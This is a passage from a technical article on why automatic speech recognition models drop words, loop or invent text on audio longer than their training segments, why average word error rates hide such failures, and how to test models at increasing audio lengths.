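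Their transducer had an encoder for the audio, a prediction network that processed the text so far, and a small joint network that combined the two and chose between a piece of text and a blank. Half of its training segments were shorter than 5.13 seconds and none was longer than 15.36. On 87 YouTube videos of 42 seconds to 30 minutes, it had a WER of 22.3%, with deletions as the main problem. The deletions increased as training went on, which is typical of a model overfitting, or adapting too closely to its training data.

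To find where the overfitting occurred, the researchers trained the whole model for 50,000 steps, then froze some parts and kept training the others. Whenever the encoder kept training, the WER on long videos was high. Training only the encoder gave worse results than training the whole model, even though it changed fewer parameters, so the number of parameters being trained couldn't explain the problem.

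They repeated the experiment with a transducer for voice search that transcribes speech as it arrives. Its training recordings had a median length of 4.8 seconds. The long test consisted of audiobook passages in a synthetic voice, with a median of 62 seconds. After 300,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| Parts that continued to train after step 50,000 | WER on long passages |
|---|---|
| All parts | 45.1% |
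| Encoder only | 48.7% |
| Prediction network only | 14.0% |

All of these versions kept improving on short search queries with more training, so a developer who tested only on short clips would not have noticed that the model was becoming much worse at transcribing long ones. Length may not be the only reason for the decline, since audiobooks also differ from search queries in vocabulary and style.

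Another test varied only the length of the audio. The researchers took a video with very many deletions and made clips of its first 10 seconds, its first 11 seconds, and so on up to 29. The first five frames contained no speech, so the model should have given the blank a high probability there, however long the clip was. After 50,000 training steps, that probability was similar at every length, but after 200,000 it varied widely, particularly for clips longer than 15 seconds, almost exactly the maximum length of the training segments. The test used only one video, chosen because the model had failed on it.

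This model's encoder processed the recording in both directions, so audio after the fifteenth second could affect even the first five frames. Transformer encoders such as Whisper's also let later audio influence earlier positions. This could explain why a transcript sometimes fails long before the audio passes the training length. If the model stops after 14 words of the 45-second clip, it has transcribed less than 6 seconds, and all the positions up to that point occurred in training. But the encoder may have produced different vectors for those 6 seconds because 39 more seconds followed them.

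An unstable blank probability can then make the beam search discard correct candidates. In one example from the study, the search began with correct candidates such as "hey guys i don't know a" alongside an empty one. The empty candidate gradually outscored the others until they dropped out of the beam. Short, common phrases replaced them, including "subscribe", which the speaker never said. The researchers think it appeared because it was frequent in the training data. The search couldn't recover the correct candidates, and the final transcript lacked most of the speech.

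Most of the extra deletions came from a few recordings like this one. The transducer may have done better in 2019 partly because the researchers had split those test recordings at silences, and partly because it used a different encoder. Regularisation (training methods that discourage overfitting) reduced the WER on the long videos from 22.3% to 14.8%.

These experiments used recurrent encoders, so they don't prove that transformer encoders fail in the same way. The CTC model in *DirectSpeech2LLM* provides some indirect evidence that they do, because it also made more errors on very long recordings. A CTC model has no separate decoder that could lose track of its position in the audio or keep generating text when it should stop, so the encoder is the most likely source of the extra errors.

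### How a loop keeps itself going

Normally the audio determines which word the decoder writes next, and the text so far helps it choose between words that sound alike. If its attention falls on the wrong part of the audio or spreads too thinly, the decoder gets little useful evidence from the audio and relies more on the earlier text.

A loop can then start with a single accidental repetition. Suppose the decoder writes "in the kitchen" twice. Language models tend to give a high probability to continuing a pattern, so a third copy becomes more likely, and a third makes a fourth more likely still. The decoder's state is also nearly the same after each copy, so its attention tends to return to the same place in the audio. If the software always picks the most probable token, no randomness interrupts the cycle. The model is unlikely to produce the end token because it receives no sign that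 the speech has finished.

In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 involved in repetition loops. They collected 102 English and Japanese clips that tended to make the model repeat itself. While the model transcribed these clips, they altered one decoder component at a time, either setting its output to zero or replacing it with the output recorded from a clip that caused no repetition. If the loop disappeared, the component had helped cause it.

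Only changes to cross-attention helped. Changes to self-attention, through which the decoder uses its own earlier text, had no measurable effect. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 of the decoder's 32 layers stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Each layer has 20 cross-attention heads, which compute their attention weights separately. Intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, head 13 in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

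This last result seems to conflict with the idea that earlier text sustains a loop. Glazer and colleagues found that during a loop, the cross-attention output in layer 18 was strong at first and then declined, while the self-attention output stayed high. They suggest that a breakdown in cross-attention triggers the loop and self-attention then maintains it, so a change to self-attention comes too late. This hypothesis doesn't fully explain why disabling a cross-attention head, which is part of the connection to the audio, should help when the problem is a loss of contact with the audio. Perhaps that head supplies misleading information about the position in the recording, and the other heads work better without it.

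The researchers didn't choose the clips for their length, and Whisper processes at most 30 seconds at a time. The triggers they observed included noise, switches between languages and real repetition. When a speaker said "hey" ten times, for example, Whisper could write it hundreds of times. A loop therefore doesn't prove that the audio was too long, because exceeding the training length is probably one of several conditions that can cause looping.

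The same group also tested how the decoder behaves when it gets poor information from the encoder. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers, and the decoder normally receives the output of the last one. The researchers gave it the output of an earlier layer instead. With output from layers up to about 22, the decoder mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes began correctly and then continued with fluent text that nobody had spoken. For a sentence that began "Yes, I need repose", it wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, it began to fall into loops, which affected around 60% of the samples. Only the last two layers gave normal transcripts.

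In the same test, Qwen2-Audio's earlier layers instead produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 files, whatever language the speaker used. The sentence may come from a dataset of emotional speech. The researchers take its repetition across files as a sign that the model falls back on memorised training text when it is uncertain.

### Which cause fits which failure

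Truncation needs none of these explanations, since it happens before the model runs.

The best explanation for why an encoder-decoder model stops early is that its attention skips ahead. In training, the end token always came when the attention had reached the end of a segment. If the attention jumps there too soon, the end token becomes probable and the model omits everything in between. This fits the large share of deletions in Google's 2019 comparison and the jump that Chorowski and colleagues observed. But the link between the jump and the end token is an inference, because Chorowski and colleagues forced their decoder to output the correct phonemes, so it couldn't stop early, and the Google study didn't report where the attention was when the transcripts ended. A transducer loses text in a similar way when it outputs too many blanks, and the encoder experiments provide direct evidence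 for this.

The evidence from transformers is strongest for repetition loops. Apple's experiment shows that removing the decoder's landmarks can cause a loop, and the work on Whisper shows that cross-attention is involved. Neither experiment produced its loops with clips longer than the training length. It is plausible that long audio disrupts cross-attention in the same way, especially given the older work on joined sentences, but researchers would have to measure a current model's attention on progressively longer clips to confirm it.

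The explanation for unrelated text is the least certain. A decoder that gets little usable information from the audio can still produce likely sentences, especially phrases that were common in training. For example, the transducer's search on a long video produced "Subscribe" as a candidate, but not as the final transcript. Skipping encoder layers made Whisper produce fluent invented text, but this is an artificial way to damage the encoder's output. Moonshine produced more invented text on clips beyond its training length, but its developers didn't investigate which part of the model was responsible.

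## Why average word error rates do not show the failure

Suppose an evaluator tests a recogniser on 1,000 clips. The model gets 5% of the words wrong on 997 short clips of 25 words each. The other three are 45-second clips of 112 words each, and their transcripts are entirely wrong, for a WER of 100%. The model has failed on every long clip, but these failures barely raise its average WER.

### Three failed clips in a thousand

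The usual average is pooled WER, which divides all the errors in the test set by all the reference words. The short clips contain 24,925 words and about 1,246 errors, and the long ones contain 336 words and 336 errors:

pooled WER = (1,246 + 336) / (24,925 + 336) = 1,582 / 25,261 = 6.3%

Some evaluators instead calculate a WER for each clip and take the mean, so a clip of 112 words counts no more than a clip of 25:

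mean WER per clip = (997 × 5% + 3 × 100%) / 1,000 = 5.3%

The median is the score of the middle clip when the evaluator sorts the clips by WER. A 25-word clip with no added words can only score 0%, 4%, 8% and so on. At this error rate, the middle clip probably has one error, with or without three more bad clips at the end of the list.

| Measure | 997 short clips only | All 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
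| Pooled WER | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Mean WER per clip | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Median WER | about 4% | about 4% |
| WER on clips over 30 seconds | no clips | 100% |

Someone who sees only the pooled WER of 6.3% has no reason to suspect a problem. Another model that got 6.3% of the words wrong in every clip, long or short, would have the same pooled WER. Its mean WER per clip would be worse, at 6.3% against 5.3%, even though it would be the better choice for long recordings.

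The same ambiguity exists within a single transcript. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, give the example of a dictation with eleven sentences of about equal length. Its WER is 9% whether the model mishears every eleventh word or drops one sentence and gets the other ten right.

An average can make the dataset with the worst failures look easier. In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) ran a small version of Whisper on several datasets and calculated a WER for each group of clips with the same speaker label. The mean was 7.9% for Common Voice (recordings by volunteers) and 11.4% for VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches). But the worst 1% of groups had a WER above 31.6% in Common Voice and above 22.8% in VoxPopuli.

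A large gap between the mean and the median can reveal a group of very bad transcripts if there are enough of them. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) reports such a gap for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, with 16.4% of 6,910 clips in the lowest quality band. In the example above, by contrast, the failures raise the mean by only 0.3 points.

Very short clips can make the mean WER too noisy to show a change that small. One error in a three-word clip gives a WER of 33%, and a few added words raise it above 100%. In the test set of *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026), 28.7% of the 1,722 segments had three words or fewer. Scores for such clips fall on a few widely spaced values, and each counts as much in the mean as the score for a 112-word clip.

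### Why a loop counts for more than a missing transcript

Added words can push WER past 100%, but missing words can't. If C is the number of reference words the model got right and M is the number of words it wrote, then

N = C + S + D

M = C + S + I

Every word in the reference transcript is either correct, replaced or missing, so substitutions and deletions together can't add more than 100% to a clip's word error rate. Insertions are limited only by the cap on the model's output length.

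A WER above 100% means that the transcript has more words than the reference, because the alignment never needs more changes than the longer text has words. Looking only for clips above 100% can therefore find loops, but will miss every truncation and early stop.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 words for one of the three long clips and none of them match the speech. The output then has 112 substitutions and 888 insertions, so the clip's WER is 893%. Its 1,000 errors add 4.0 points to pooled WER, compared with 4.9 points from all 997 short clips. If the other two long clips fail as before, pooled WER is 9.8%.

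How much a loop adds to the average word error rate depends largely on the output cap, so two models with the same fault can have very different averages. Under Whisper's limit of 448 tokens, a loop that repeats three words 120 times produces about 360 errors, which would add 1.4 points. Jeffries and colleagues limited Moonshine to six tokens per second of audio to avoid repeated output, which would allow 270 tokens for the 45-second clip.

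An evaluator might treat the looping clip as an outlier and either cap its WER at 100% or discard it. Capping returns pooled WER to 6.3%, and the clip still counts as a complete failure. Discarding the clip lowers pooled WER to 5.8%, which is less than if the model had written nothing for that clip, so the model gets a better score for a worse failure. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) argues that a measure used for ranking should be "unfoolable", meaning that there is no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system, and discarding outliers fails that test.

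Some measures, such as match error rate, have an upper limit. Match error rate divides the errors by C + S + D + I, so insertions increase both parts of the fraction and the result can't exceed 100%. This stops one loop from dominating the average, but three failures in a thousand clips would still be hard to notice. A different paper also called *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) cites a survey in which 86.6% of speech recognition papers used WER and fewer than 1% used match error rate.

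Zolkepli found a real case of this distortion in a version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica had adapted to Malay. On 4,694 clips of Malaysian speech, the adapted model had a WER of 60.7%, compared with 31.8% for the standard large-v3 model. When Zolkepli excluded the roughly 1% of clips in which the adapted model wrote the same token at least six times in a row, its WER fell to 33.9%. If the excluded clips were of typical length, the model made about 27 errors in them for every word spoken. Zolkepli reports both figures. Readers who saw only the 60.7% could think the model did poorly on every clip, and those who saw only the 33.9% would not know that about one transcript in a hundred is useless.

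### How long audio drops out of test sets

An average word error rate (WER) barely reflects failures on long audio if the test set contains hardly any long audio. The clean test set of LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, has 2,620 clips, and only nine last more than 30 seconds. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the set's total length as 5.4 hours. If each of the nine clips lasted 35 seconds, a model that truncated them at 30 would lose 45 seconds of audio, which would add only about 0.2 percentage points to pooled WER. Even if the model got every word in those clips wrong, it would add no more than about 1.6 points, unless it also inserted words.

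Jeffries and colleagues left these nine clips out when they tested Whisper without padding. This was reasonable given Whisper's 30-second limit, and they disclosed it. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* also reports that the researchers trimmed recordings to fit Qwen2-Audio's limit, then checked that the answers to the answerable questions were still audible. Such decisions make a comparison fairer, but they remove the recordings that would show what happens beyond the limit.

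Other common datasets are no better for this purpose. Katkov and Liotta give an average clip length of 5.1 seconds for Common Voice, 10.0 for VoxPopuli and 12.3 for LibriSpeech. The people who build these datasets usually cut long recordings into pieces that contain speech, which removes quiet stretches and makes the clips short.

Zolkepli measured how much the number of failures found depends on the choice of dataset. He ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several datasets and counted a failure when the model output the same token six or more times in a row, or output words where a voice activity detector found no speech.

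| Collection | Kind of audio | Failures | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | company conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
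| VoxPopuli | parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | curated read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

Most of these failures were unrelated to audio length. AudioSet clips, which last about ten seconds, accounted for 93% of them, and the rule for counting failures did not depend on duration. Many were words that the model invented over music or noise.

Zolkepli emphasises the difference between AudioSet and GigaSpeech, since both contain YouTube audio but only GigaSpeech is cut down to the parts with speech. Cutting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AudioSet is a collection of everyday sounds and many of its clips contain no speech, which gives a model more chances to invent words. The table still shows that someone who tested only on VoxPopuli could conclude that Whisper almost never fails in these ways. Someone who tested only on short clips could be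 just as wrong about long audio.

### What the Open ASR Leaderboard separates, and what it still averages

The Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face hosts, compared 86 systems on 12 datasets in March 2026. Its main English ranking covers audio shorter than 30 seconds, the length of Whisper's input. The organisers cut longer recordings into pieces of at most 30 seconds for this ranking, with a few exceptions. A separate ranking covers longer English recordings.

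Srivastav and colleagues keep the two apart because 32% of the open models on the leaderboard use Whisper's encoder or a version of it. Models may also differ in how they split long recordings and in how much context they had in training. The separation does change the comparison, as the average WERs of four models show:

| Model | Short audio | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
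| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 12.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Canary-Qwen-2.5B leads Whisper large-v3 by 1.8 points on short audio but matches it on long recordings. The higher WERs in the last column don't reflect length alone, because the long recordings come from a different mix of datasets, including interviews and company calls where people hesitate and repeat themselves.

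An average of 11.2% could also come from two very different systems. One might get about 11 words in every hundred wrong throughout, while another might miss 5% of the speech completely and get 6.5% of the words wrong in the rest (0.95 × 6.5% + 5% ≈ 11.2%). If a system splits recordings, its score depends on both the splitting software and the model, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle the whole recording at once.

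The average also doesn't show where in a recording the errors occur. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) shows how to locate them, though it studies speech synthesis rather than recognition. The researchers had a model read long texts aloud, transcribed the speech with Whisper and calculated WER for each ten-second stretch. WER was 2.7% in the first ten seconds and 11.2% between 40 and 50 seconds, near the model's training length.

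The choice of datasets can affect a model's average word error rate (WER) more than the differences between models do. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) gave long-form averages of 6.43% for Whisper large-v3 and 6.68% for Parakeet CTC 1.1B. Four months later they were 11.2% and 12.9%. The average for RevAI Fusion, a commercial system, rose from 5.04%, as reported in The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*, to 9.54%. Three unrelated systems are unlikely to have all become so much worse. The leaderboard grew from 11 datasets to 12 in the same period, so a harder dataset probably caused the rise. If the new dataset joined three others in the long-form average, Whisper's WER on it would have to be about 25%.

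The long-form ranking now uses four datasets, with 320 hours of audio in total. The three hours of TED talks make up less than 1% of that audio. If the average weights the datasets equally, as its description suggests, the talks determine a quarter of the score, as much as the 159 hours of interviews.

Rankings by average WER are fragile even for short audio. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared every pair of the top 20 models on the leaderboard's eight short-form datasets. In 32% of the pairs, removing a single dataset could eliminate the better model's lead. The top two models were 0.11 points apart. In this section's worked example, three failed clips raised pooled WER by 1.3 points. On one of eight equally weighted datasets, that increase would raise a model's average by 0.16 points, enough to reverse the order of the top two.

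### What to report beside the average

WER by duration bucket is the most important addition, because it separates the three long clips in the example from the 997 short ones. One boundary should fall at the length of the model's training segments, and each bucket's WER should appear with its number of clips and words. All three long clips failed, but with so few clips the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate extends down to 29%.

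The bucket for the longest audio shouldn't start at a short length. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), WER on MELD, a dataset of television dialogue, fell from 73.3% for utterances of up to 10 words to 38.8% for those of 30 words or more. A failure beyond 30 seconds could easily be hidden in that last bucket, because 30 words take only about 12 seconds at the pace of the 45-second example and just 0.6% of the utterances were in the bucket. The high WER for short utterances, which makes longer speech look easier, may come partly from dividing by so few words.

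Within each bucket, substitutions, deletions and insertions need separate totals. Many deletions suggest truncation or an early stop, and many insertions suggest a loop. These totals still don't show where the missing words were. On whispered speech, Mansoor and colleagues measured similar WERs for two commercial systems, 30.5% for AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro and 34.7% for Zoom Scribe. The AssemblyAI model dropped the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 clips, and Zoom Scribe did so on none. Sixteen clips are too few to establish a difference between the systems, but counting missing endings takes little effort and also works for long audio.

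The report should also give the number of clips that exceed a stated WER. Mansoor and colleagues use three thresholds: above 30% for a clip that needs several corrections, at least 50% for a failed clip, and at least 90% for one that is almost entirely lost. In the example, 0.3% of all clips are almost entirely lost, including every clip over 30 seconds. Thresholds can miss truncation, though. If a model transcribes only the first 30 seconds of a 35-second clip and the speaker talks at an even pace, the WER is only about 14%, so a check for missing endings is still needed.

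An evaluator should read the worst transcripts in each bucket and publish them if the data can be shared. Google's researchers found that a few recordings accounted for most of their transducer's extra deletions, which they could not have learned from an average over all recordings. A wide confidence interval can be an early sign of such a problem. Mansoor and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the same clips, and the interval for the AssemblyAI model's word error rate of 30.5% ran from 14.6% to 55.8%. There were only 16 clips, so the result for each sample depended heavily on how many times the failed ones were drawn.

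Stating which average the report uses also helps. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) specifies that its WERs are pooled and lists the number of error-free clips beside them. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a table of each clip's reference, output, error counts and duration. With that table, anyone can calculate a different average or move the bucket boundaries without running the model again.

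An evaluation report should list every excluded clip, with its duration and the reason for excluding it, including clips for which the system returned nothing. When Mansoor and colleagues tested Google's Gemini on 100 clips with people talking in the background, it returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of them. They scored those as empty transcripts, which have a WER of 100%, and reported the WER for the other 33 separately, at 40.3%. If the clips were of similar length, the WER for all 100 was about 80%.

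## Testing a model at increasing audio lengths

Reporting WER by duration bucket only helps if the buckets for long audio contain enough clips. In most test sets those buckets are nearly empty, so evaluators usually have to make the clips themselves. The goal is to vary only the length of the audio and see at which lengths the errors change.

### Which lengths to test

For a model trained on 30-second segments, good test lengths are 10, 20, 28, 32, 45, 60, 120 and 300 seconds. Clips of 28 and 32 seconds can contain nearly the same speech, so a large difference between their results suggests a limit at 30 seconds. The 20- and 28-second clips provide the baseline. Ten-second clips are less suitable as a baseline because they give the model little context, which Jeffries and colleagues expected to raise WER. The longer clips show whether errors stay level, increase slowly or increase suddenly.

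The audio lengths to test depend on the model. Yao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *WnW* that the feature extractor of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a speech LLM, uses a single 300-second window. A test of that model also needs clips just under and just over five minutes.

The set should include the longest recording the system will receive in normal use. The speech LLM in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, for example, still worked well at 15 times its training length but failed at 60 times. The eight lengths above stop at ten times the training length, so an equivalent set for this model would have missed the failure.

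Some faults remove a predictable share of the words. At the speaking pace of the 45-second example, and with 1.3 tokens a word, the deletions would be roughly as follows:

| Fault | 28 s | 32 s | 45 s | 60 s | 120 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 30 seconds | 0% | 6% | 33% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output cap of 448 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |

If the measured deletions match neither row, the model is probably stopping early or skipping speech.

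### Keeping the speech comparable

The cleanest design uses accurately transcribed recordings of at least five minutes. The evaluator picks a starting point in each recording and cuts eight clips that start there, one for each length. All eight have the same speakers, microphone and topic, and they begin with the same ten seconds of speech. If the model transcribes those ten seconds correctly in the short clips but not in the 120-second clip, and its decoder always picks the most probable token, the extra audio is almost certainly the cause. Google's researchers made clips this way from a single video when they studied their transducer.

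Each cut has to fall between two words. A forced aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to its audio, gives the start and end time of every word. The evaluator can then cut the audio and the reference transcript at the same place. The clips will be slightly longer or shorter than planned, which is harmless as long as the 28-second clips stay under the limit and the 32-second clips stay over it.

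Many languages have few long recordings with transcripts, so researchers often join short clips instead. Alabi, Herreilers and colleagues (2026) used both long recordings and joined clips in *From Monolingual to Multilingual*, and their results show the weaknesses of each. For each of seven South African languages, they trained two CTC models on 50 hours of clips of up to 30 seconds. One was a Conformer, a transformer with added convolution layers, and the other used Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing every position with every other.

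On natural clips longer than 30 seconds, the average WER rose from 35.5% to 37.9% for the Conformer and from 32.9% to 35.4% for Mamba. The change varied greatly between languages. In both models, WER rose by about six points for Xitsonga but fell by 1.5 to 2 points for isiXhosa. Extra length is unlikely to have made transcription easier, so the long isiXhosa clips probably contained easier speech. Similarly, the long Xitsonga clips could have contained harder speech, which would exaggerate the effect of length.

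For four of the languages, Alabi and colleagues also joined clips into recordings one to four minutes long. They used one speaker per recording, kept scripted and unscripted speech apart, and put 0.12 seconds of silence between clips. Both models made more errors as the recordings got longer, but the increase was slightly smaller for Mamba. Joining clips gives better control of the content, but every join is an abrupt change that doesn't occur in normal speech. The baseline was separate short clips, so the joins may have caused some of the measured increase in errors.

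To separate the effect of the joins from the effect of length, the evaluator can join three 8-second clips into one of about 24 seconds, which is still within the training length. If the model does worse on the joined clip than on the three separate ones, the joins cause errors. The evaluator can then use joined clips of this length as the baseline for longer ones.

LibriSpeech-Long, a widely used test set, is a compromise between natural and joined audio. It consists of neighbouring clips from the LibriSpeech audiobooks merged into recordings of up to four minutes, so the reader stays the same and the text continues. The two English test sets that Yao and colleagues used contain 477 recordings in total, which is plenty for lengths up to 120 seconds, but the 300-second test needs other material.

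Audiobooks also lack the interruptions, overlapping voices and pauses of a meeting. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the speech LLM Voxtral-mini-3b had a WER of 6.8% on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech-Long and 23.5% on PriMock57, which contains 57 simulated medical consultations. Length alone is unlikely to explain this gap. To measure how length affects accuracy on meetings, an evaluator should compare whole meetings with short clips from the same meetings, not with audiobooks.

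### Two runs, scored in ten-second stretches

Testers should run every clip through the system twice, once with automatic windowing off and once with it on. The run without windowing tests the model itself, because the model has to process each clip whole. The run with windowing should keep all other settings as in production, so that it shows the output users will get.

With windowing off, Whisper should either return an error on a 32-second clip or produce a truncated transcript. The evaluator should record which happens, because a production system can end up running without windowing by accident.

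For each length, the results table should include the three error counts and the ratio of words in the transcript to words spoken. The same counts for each ten-second stretch of the recording show where the errors occur. If the software truncates the audio, almost every word is missing after the same point in every recording. If the model stops early, the missing part starts at a different point in each recording. If the encoder performs poorly on long input in general, errors may increase in every stretch, including the first.

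*Speaking Longer Than Learned* describes a way to score a transcript in ten-second windows. The researchers used an aligner to find the time of each transcribed word, matched the transcript to the correct text, and assigned each error to the window that contained its word. A missing word has no time in the transcript, so they placed it between its neighbours. They then pooled the errors in each window over all recordings.

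The evaluator should align the reference transcript with the audio. Every spoken word then has a reliable time, even if the model left it out, and only words the model inserted have to be timed from the words around them. This matters most when a model drops two minutes of speech, because the words on either side of the gap give little indication of where the missing ones belong.

Whisper large-v3 had a healthy curve in the same study. On 281 real audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech-Long, its WER was between 1.6% and 2.2% in every 30-second stretch of the first three and a half minutes. The software must have split these recordings into windows, so the result is evidence about Whisper with windowing, on clear speech.

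### How accuracy changes with length

In the published tests, CTC models get gradually worse as the audio gets longer, while several speech LLMs stay accurate at first and then fail abruptly. Encoder-decoder models whose attention can move freely probably fail the same way as the speech LLMs, judging by Google's 2019 comparison. The studies used different audio and training lengths, so this is only a rough ranking of designs.

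The clearest example is the test on joined audiobook clips in *DirectSpeech2LLM*. The encoder in this system labels some frames as blank and averages them into one extra vector. The researchers tested the speech LLM with and without this vector, alongside the CTC baseline:

| Recording length | Multiple of training length | Speech LLM with extra vector | Speech LLM without it | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
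| 1 minute | 3 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 2.97% | 2.60% | 3.71% |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 14.26% | 4.22% | 5.08% |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 38.48% | 33.12% | 12.37% |

The speech LLM's WER jumped between five and ten minutes of audio with the extra vector, and between ten and 20 minutes without it. The researchers suspect that the vector, which always comes first in the input, misleads the language model about position in long recordings.

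The researchers don't state how many recordings they used, but these figures may come from only one for each length. A WER of 0.62% is one error in 161 words, which is about a minute of audiobook speech. The five-minute figures fit 21, 24 and 30 errors in 808 words, also about the right number for one recording. If there was only one recording for each length, another could give a different breaking point. The researchers also limited the language model's output to about 10% more words than the CTC model wrote, so the table can't show how long a loop would have continued without that limit.

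The 2024 test of Moonshine is still useful because it covered the range around the training length in detail. Its longest clips lasted only 55 seconds, so the increase in invented text shows that this failure can begin at less than twice the training length. Jeffries and colleagues published the result as a chart of total WER, without separate counts of missing and added words, and their output cap would have shortened any loops.

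Larger benchmarks cover more models but use wider duration buckets. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChronosAudio*, had a synthetic voice read Wikipedia passages and tested 16 models on the recordings. Their transcription score combines word accuracy with similarity of meaning, and higher is better:

| Models | 30 s to 5 min | 5 to 10 min | 10 to 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 28.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
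| Eight closed models, average | 44.4 | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 41.9 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45.8 | 24.2 | 13.9 |

The averages for closed models in this table are calculated from the individual scores of all eight models. Luo and colleagues report lower averages (42.66, 15.64 and 3.86), which match the scores of only five of the models. The other three scored best on the longest recordings.

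The decline is large, but the benchmark can't show where it begins. The shortest bucket starts at 30 seconds, so there is no baseline within the training length of many models, and the bucket mixes half-minute clips with five-minute ones. Truncation could explain some of the low scores, since the software for Qwen2-Audio, one of the open models, keeps only 30 seconds of audio. All eight open models scored zero on the longest recordings, which may partly reflect a floor in the scoring.

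Truncation is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o-Audio. Its summarisation score fell only from 78.7 to 73.3 between the shortest and longest buckets, while its transcription score fell from 41.9 to 5.6. The model apparently received enough of the audio to summarise it but couldn't transcribe it all. An output cap or an early stop would fit this pattern. Testing a model only on summaries of long recordings, or on questions about them, could therefore miss a serious transcription failure.

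*OMNILINGUAL-MSASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on 297 recordings of real conversations, lasting from 20 seconds to 30 minutes. The models had to write down who said what and when, in a fixed format that a program could read. For two commercial models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the share of readable outputs dropped markedly on recordings of 15 to 30 minutes, though not to zero. An unreadable output may contain a loop, but it may also be a usable transcript in the wrong format.

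Among the readable outputs, timestamps got worse as recordings got longer, but word errors increased much less. These error rates may make the models look more stable than they are, because Ge and colleagues excluded unreadable outputs. In Korean, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash produced readable output for 70% of recordings, with a WER of 31.5% when scored speaker by speaker. If the other 30% count as completely wrong and all recordings contain the same number of words, its WER is about 52%. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 27.7% with every output readable, so the gap between the two models is much larger than in the published error rates.

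Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash also produced readable output for at least 98% of recordings in each of the six languages. Speech LLMs therefore don't necessarily break down within half an hour, and how a model was trained probably matters more than which family it belongs to.

### How many clips are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all clips of a given length. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent clips is

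(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 clips can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clips:

| Clips without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
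| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that transcribes 10,000 long recordings a month could pass a test of 300 clips and still return about 100 bad transcripts every month.

The calculation assumes that the clips are independent, but clips from the same recording aren't. If a model fails because of a particular voice or background noise, it will probably fail on several clips from that recording. The 297 recordings that Ge and colleagues used come from at most 60 long videos, and some may overlap. A test with no failures on them would therefore support a weaker conclusion than a test with no failures on 297 independent recordings.

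The evaluator should therefore use one starting point per recording and as many different speakers as possible. Three hundred five-minute recordings come to 25 hours of audio. Each recording yields eight clips totaling just over ten minutes, so a full run processes about 51 hours. Running the same clip several times doesn't add to the sample, but it can reveal intermittent failures, such as the loops in VibeVoice-ASR.

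### A pass rule, and when to repeat the test

The evaluator should set the pass rule before seeing any results. For a system that must handle recordings of up to five minutes, the rule could set three requirements at every length, with production settings. First, none of 300 independent clips may fail, where failure means a WER of at least 50% or a missing ending. Second, pooled WER may be at most one percentage point higher than for the 20- and 28-second clips from the same recordings. Third, the deletion rate in each ten-second stretch, pooled over all recordings, may be at most twice that of the 28-second clips.

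These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a hospital will need stricter ones than a podcast search engine. A strict rule also rejects some good systems. A model that fails on one clip in a thousand has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 clips. A larger sample can allow for a failure, since one in about 475 clips supports the same 1% limit as none in 300. The evaluator has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding clips until the system passes makes the limit look better than it is.

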